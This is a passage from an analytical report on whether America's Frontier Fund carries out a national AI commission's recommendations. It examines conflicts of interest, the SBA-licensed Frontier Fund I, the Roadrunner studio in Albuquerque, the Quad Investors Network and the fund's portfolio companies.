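The Tech Transparency Project questioned that trust in May 2022, before the fund had formally launched. Schmidt had chaired a commission that asked for more public spending on chips and AI, and he held investments in both, including stakes in Rebellion Defense, which makes military AI software, and the machine-learning company Abacus.ai. Tomorrow Ventures, an investment firm he founded, held nearly a million shares in the chip company Navitas Semiconductor. The watchdog later reported, based on records it obtained, that Schmidt had also personally consulted lawmakers on the bill that became the CHIPS Act.

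Besides objecting to Schmidt choosing companies for the fund, the watchdog worried that the fund's close government ties might make its investments look like official endorsements. The prospect of a defence contract could then raise the value of shares that insiders already held. The fund's leaders might also know about government plans before other investors did. The watchdog pointed to Louie's venture firm, Alsop Louie Partners, and to Michèle Flournoy, a director of the fund at its launch, whose consulting firm had co-founded an investment firm in the security industry.

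In-Q-Tel offers a precedent. The Tech Transparency Project cites a 2016 Wall Street Journal report that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's trustees had a financial connection with companies it had backed. This suggests that such overlaps are hard to avoid when a technology investor recruits its board from people who know the industry and the government well, though it doesn't prove that anyone made an improper decision.

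These were warnings about what could happen. The watchdog did not identify a deal in which the fund had invested in a company Schmidt owned, and it could hardly have done so before the launch.

According to Fox Business, the fund replied that donors have no role in its investments or daily work because it is a nonprofit. If donors have no such role, that answers the charge that Schmidt or Thiel could steer public money to their own companies. But nonprofit status doesn't guarantee this, because American law lets donors sit on a charity's board. The reply also leaves out directors and managers, who do have a role, and a donor could still gain if the fund independently chose a company the donor already owned.

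Four disclosures would put the reply to the test:

- the owners of the general partner and their shares of its profits
- each investment's date and price, with any stakes that donors, directors or managers held in the company at the time
- the donors behind the grants that came through intermediaries
- the fund's conflict-of-interest rules and a record of who withdrew from which decisions

The second would be the most useful, because it would show whether the overlaps that critics feared had occurred.

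### The iCOUNTER case

One conflict of interest became public because of the federal licence. A licensed fund needs the SBA's written permission before it finances a company with close ties to the fund's own people. In April 2026, Frontier Fund I Alpha asked for permission to finance iCOUNTER, a Dallas company, according to the SBA's *Frontier Fund I Alpha, LP; Notice Seeking Exemption Under Section 312* (2026).

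John Watters, who owned 3% of the general partner, also owned more than 10% of iCOUNTER. He was a limited partner in Frontier Fund I Alpha and its paid consultant as well. As an investor in the fund, he would want it to pay a low price for iCOUNTER's shares, but he would want a high price as an owner of the company. His stake in iCOUNTER could easily be worth more to him than his share of the general partner, so the fund's other investors, and the government as guarantor of its loans, had reason to want an independent check on the price.

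The SBA classed the deal as a conflict of interest and gave the public 15 days to comment. It did not accuse Watters or the fund of wrongdoing in its notice, and the rules required the request for permission. The conflict did not involve Schmidt or any other member of the commission.

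## Whether the fund carries out the commission's recommendations

The claim that America's Frontier Fund carries out the commission's recommendations could mean three things. It could mean that the fund's founders agree with the commission about the problem, and their own statements are enough to establish that. It could mean that the fund does something the commission proposed, in which case it would have to do the same kind of work, with similar participants and on a scale that matters. Or it could mean that someone with authority gave the fund the job, which would require a law, contract or order assigning the work.

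The founders of America's Frontier Fund agree with the commission, but the fund's work only partly matches the commission's recommendations. The match is closest in Albuquerque, where the fund helps scientists start companies. Nobody has produced a law, contract or order that gave the fund the job of carrying out the recommendations.

### The founders' case for the fund

Louie's launch interviews in mid-2022 followed the commission's argument closely. He told Fox Business that the United States had "outsourced its hard technology investments to countries like China", and that he wanted to attract Wall Street money going to places like Shanghai. He said chips came first because everything else is built on them. He also thought fusion power and a new generation of quantum computers were close, and that "a lot of bad things happen" if a rival gets them first.

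Louie told CyberScoop that the fund's most important metric was the diversity of the supply chain. He wanted chip production that a hostile country could not threaten from 110 miles away, as China can threaten Taiwan's. The commission had made the same point, with the same figure, in its final report.

He also said that China was willing to put $1.4 trillion into fields such as microelectronics and clean energy. That figure seems to come from press estimates of a 2020 Chinese infrastructure plan, which also covered 5G networks and other construction, so it is a poor measure of what China spends on new technology companies.

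Louie's interviews show that he still believed what he had signed as a commissioner. They are weaker evidence that the fund grew out of the commission's work, because by 2022 much of Washington agreed with those views, and a founder who had never read the final report could have said much the same. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, was warning of a "grave national security threat" if Congress failed to pass its chip bill.

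### How FrontierCast chooses technologies

FrontierCast is the fund's method for deciding where to invest. It relies partly on backcasting, which means working back from a desired future to the steps that would lead there. If the goal were for American factories to package the most advanced chips by 2035, the fund's staff would ask what materials, machines and skills those factories would need, which of these the country lacks, and which young companies might supply them.

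GovConWire reports that the staff then examine each technology's science, market demand, economics and geopolitics. The method is meant to find technologies that are "both strategically valuable and economically attractive", according to Kando, a business directory that appears to reproduce the fund's launch statement.

The commission wanted the White House to do something similar for the whole country by writing a national technology strategy. America's Frontier Fund says on its mission page that it chooses investments partly to signal strategic priorities to its partners, which is a modest version of the same role. But a White House strategy could direct federal budgets, while FrontierCast can direct only the fund's own money and perhaps persuade other investors. Its two requirements also limit which projects the fund can take on. A technology that the country needs but no investor could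 profit from would fail the second.

### Who connected the fund to the commission

The mission page describes a "growing global technology competition" and compares the prize to America's gains from the space race. It does not mention the commission. Neither do the fund's announcement of New Mexico's investment in November 2022 or its February 2023 release about a new advisory group. The founders had also left the commission out of their tax application, and their May 2022 release on the Quad Investors Network mentioned it only as one of Louie's past jobs.

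CyberScoop, the policy analyst James Lewis and the Tech Transparency Project, all outsiders, connected the fund to the commission's recommendations. The Tech Transparency Project wrote that the fund "appears to fill a role" the commission had suggested, referring to the investment consortium. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, used the phrase "privatized version of the AI Commission" for a different organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

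The founders' silence counts against a mandate, because an organisation with an official assignment would normally advertise it, especially if it was seeking government clients. The silence doesn't rule out the commission's influence, since investors want to hear about returns and mentioning a closed advisory panel would have added little to the pitch.

### The "White House backed" label

CyberScoop offered two facts that might justify this label: Louie's seat on President Biden's intelligence advisory board and the White House's announcement of the Quad Investors Network. Louie held the seat as an individual, and the announcement was about the network. The White House did not answer the reporter's question about the fund.

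America's Frontier Fund's *Heidi Crebo-Rediker and Karl Mehta Join America's Frontier Fund* (2022) uses weaker words, calling the Quad Investor Network "an independent consortium welcomed by the White House" and by the other three governments. OODA Loop's *America's Frontier Fund and the Quad Investor Network*, an analysis by a security consultancy, goes further than CyberScoop and says the fund grew out of the White House's creation of the network. That cannot be right, because the founders incorporated the fund in September 2021, more than eight months before the network was announced.

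Federal backing came later and from elsewhere, through the loan programme that the Small Business Administration (SBA) runs with the Pentagon. Smith (2025), in *DOD, SBA Publish Approved Funds for Critical Tech Investment*, explains how a fund joins. Its managers submit their track record, strategy and fund structure. Officials carry out financial and legal checks, and the SBA's investment committee interviews the managers. Those who pass receive a "Green Light" letter inviting them to raise private capital and apply for a licence. They cannot start investing under the programme until they have the licence.

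By March 2026 the programme had chosen 23 of more than 386 applicants (about 6%), according to another fund's memo that Mathews saw. Frontier Fund I therefore passed a demanding test of whether its managers could run a fund in technologies that the Pentagon considers critical. But officials did not ask it to carry out the commission's recommendations, and they gave the same approval to funds with no connection to the commission.

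### The Quad Investors Network and the proposed consortium

The Quad is a diplomatic partnership of the United States, Japan, Australia and India. Its investors' network resembles the commission's investment consortium in that both would combine American and foreign money to back new technology, but the two are less alike in their details.

| | The commission's consortium | Quad Investors Network |
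|---|---|---|
| Participants | The United States and unnamed foreign partners | Private investors, executives and researchers from four countries |
| Technology | AI that "advances and/or protects democratic values" | Foundational technologies, including chips, 5G and 6G, quantum, energy, materials and biotechnology |
| Main task | Encourage investment in early-stage companies | Encourage joint research and investment, and strengthen supply chains |
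| Model | In-Q-Tel, which invests its own money | A network that America's Frontier Fund manages |

The biggest difference is authority. The four governments kept their own channel for technology policy, a working group on critical and emerging technologies that was one of six leader-level groups listed by the White House (2022). The network was private, so it could introduce investors to one another and suggest projects, but it could not commit any government's money. The Pax Silica consortium does include government money, so it is closer to the commission's idea in this respect.

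The network also started slowly. Karl Mehta, a technology entrepreneur, became its chairman in November 2022, about five months after the announcement, and he still had to select its members. The network still had official approval in May 2023, when the White House (2023) listed it under "Investment" in its fact sheet for the Quad leaders' summit in Hiroshima. The fund's releases from 2022 and 2023 describe the network's aims but do not name any company the network had financed.

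The fund later changed Mehta's title to "Chairman Emeritus", as its undated *Team & Board of Directors* page shows. In 2026 the fund describes its platform as investment funds, Roadrunner and a foundation, and omits the network. The network may continue separately, but the fund no longer presents it as a main activity. If the network was the fund's version of the consortium, it had official goodwill but little visible investment.

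### The companies the fund has backed

The fund's list of target technologies is almost the same as the commission's. In November 2022 America's Frontier Fund named seven of the commission's eight priorities as targets for Frontier Fund I: AI, semiconductors, biotechnology, quantum computing, advanced networks, advanced manufacturing and energy. It left out robotics and autonomy. Most lists of strategic technologies from those years contain the same items, which weakens the overlap as evidence that the fund is carrying out the commission's recommendations.

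The fund's investments are more informative. Venture Capital Archive, a database of investment firms, lists 16 companies in the fund's portfolio, plus Roadrunner, the fund's own start-up studio. Parts of the entry are out of date, since it still shows two departed founders on the team. *America's Frontier Fund*, an entry in another database, Fundable, lists only four investments. It identifies the fund as the lead investor, the one that negotiates the terms of a financing round, in three of them. Neither database gives the amount each company received.

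The four companies in Fundable's count are:

- Tacta Systems, which works on giving robots a sense of touch
- Antheia, which uses engineered yeast to make ingredients for medicines
- Revalia Bio, which tests treatments on donated human organs
- Foundation Alloy, which develops new metal alloys and ways to make parts from them

All four companies fit a broad reading of the commission's priorities. Antheia also fits Louie's argument about supply chains, since it could make drug ingredients in the United States that the country now imports. Louie had said that the work "starts with chips", but none of the four is a chip company. Blashek had told CyberScoop that the fund would begin by studying chip packaging, new materials and chip design tools, along with quantum technology and factories.

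The longer list is more mixed. Venus Aerospace, listed as Venus Aero, builds engines for very fast flight, which have an obvious military use. ModRetro makes handheld consoles for old video games, and these don't clearly serve any of the commission's priorities. The list also includes iCOUNTER, the company behind the conflict-of-interest notice of April 2026.

The commission wanted public money to fill gaps that private investors left. To show that the fund does this, one would need to know which of these companies had struggled to raise money before it invested. The fund led three of four rounds, which is mildly encouraging because other investors often wait for someone to lead, but someone else might have led them if the fund hadn't.

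### Roadrunner Studios and moving research to market

Roadrunner, the fund's venture studio, is its closest match to the commission's proposals. A venture studio helps create companies, whereas an ordinary venture firm waits for founders to come to it. Roadrunner's staff visit laboratories, look for research that might become a product, and help the scientist recruit colleagues and raise money. The commission wanted its proposed National Technology Foundation and regional technology clusters to do similar work.

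The studio opened in a former mattress factory in Albuquerque, near the Sandia and Los Alamos national laboratories. Mathews (2024) reported in *New Mexico’s sovereign wealth fund is investing $50M* that it had three companies by September 2024. One was Hydrosonics, which is developing a cheaper way to make hydrogen fuel by splitting water with electricity. Roadrunner's staff met Hydrosonics' founder, Luis Chavez, a former Los Alamos researcher, on a scouting trip. Within a year of moving to Albuquerque, he had raised about $875,000 in venture capital, plus state support that did not require him to give up shares.

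The commission thought the country handled this step badly, and the fund is carrying it out with scientists and a building. But the scale is small. About $20 million of New Mexico's $50 million for Roadrunner's first fund was to pay for the studio, whereas the commission had wanted each regional cluster to receive $50 million every year.

New Mexico officials want such companies to stay, unlike Microsoft, which began in Albuquerque and then left for Washington state. Chris Cassidy, who oversees the state's private equity investments, said he was willing to be Roadrunner's main investor to make sure it started there. He measures early success by how many companies and skilled people move to the city.

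In 2022 the founders promised a national network of studios across the "American heartland", with Albuquerque as its headquarters. Albuquerque was still the only site in September 2024, although Roadrunner was also working with laboratories in Michigan, Tennessee and California. The fund mentions no second studio in its 2026 description of Roadrunner.

### Proposals that only a government could carry out

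A private fund could not carry out most of the commission's agenda. The tax credit for chip factories had to come from Congress, and only the executive branch could restrict exports of chipmaking machines, put the Vice President in charge of a technology council or open a science dialogue with Beijing. The disclosure rules that Louie wanted for Chinese investment in start-ups also needed the force of law.

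The commission wanted the Pentagon to quadruple its contracts with young technology companies, a step only the Pentagon can take. The fund may prepare companies to win Pentagon contracts. In 2026 it tells founders that finding customers is often harder than finding capital, and it offers them contacts and help selling to the government.

The fund is too small to carry out the commission's recommendations on research spending. If Frontier Fund I raised and borrowed the full $315 million reported, it would have about a third of what the commission wanted for the National Technology Foundation's first year alone. The $315 million is about 0.5% of the $62 billion the commission requested for non-defence AI research over five years. The fund would also buy shares in companies, so none of its money would go to university computing or basic research.

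People connected with the commission pursued its larger goals through Congress instead. According to Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, Schmidt and his associates played a major part in shaping the CHIPS Act. The law provided $39 billion for factories, more than 100 times the reported maximum size of Frontier Fund I.

### Slow projects and "outsized returns"

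A fund that promises "outsized returns" has a reason to avoid the projects most important to national security if they are slow or only moderately profitable. Rick Ledgett, a former senior National Security Agency official who now works for an investment firm, told CyberScoop that a company or investor looking for profit may make a choice that is "great for profit, but not so good for national security". He thought the fund addressed this tension.

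The founders replied that they had designed the fund to be patient. They said the nonprofit around it would protect the mission and that they would put returns into later funds and companies. On their mission page, they criticise American venture capital for "too often neglecting foundational technologies with long time horizons". In 2026 the fund goes further, telling company founders that difficulty, cost and delay protect those who persist by keeping competitors away, which would mean that slow projects can be the most profitable.

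The federal loans support part of the reply. The SBA (2024) designed one type of loan for investors who hold shares for a long time, and a fund that has nothing to repay for ten years can wait for a factory to start production.

But patience only helps with projects that eventually make money. A backup chip supplier that the country would need only if a war cut off Taiwan would sell few chips in peacetime, when its chips might cost more than Taiwan's. It would serve as insurance, which benefits the whole country but earns the owner very little. Waiting 20 years would not change that, so FrontierCast should reject the project as economically unattractive. For such cases, the commission recommended grants and tax credits, which don't have to earn a return.

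The fund also seems to have moved away from the earliest and riskiest companies. In 2022 Blashek described investments of $500,000 to $10 million, with about $1 million as the ideal. Venture Capital Archive now lists $5 million to $25 million, starting at Series A, usually a company's first large round of venture capital. Larger, later investments suit a fund that may have loans to repay, but they leave Roadrunner to do most of the work that the commission thought private investors neglected.
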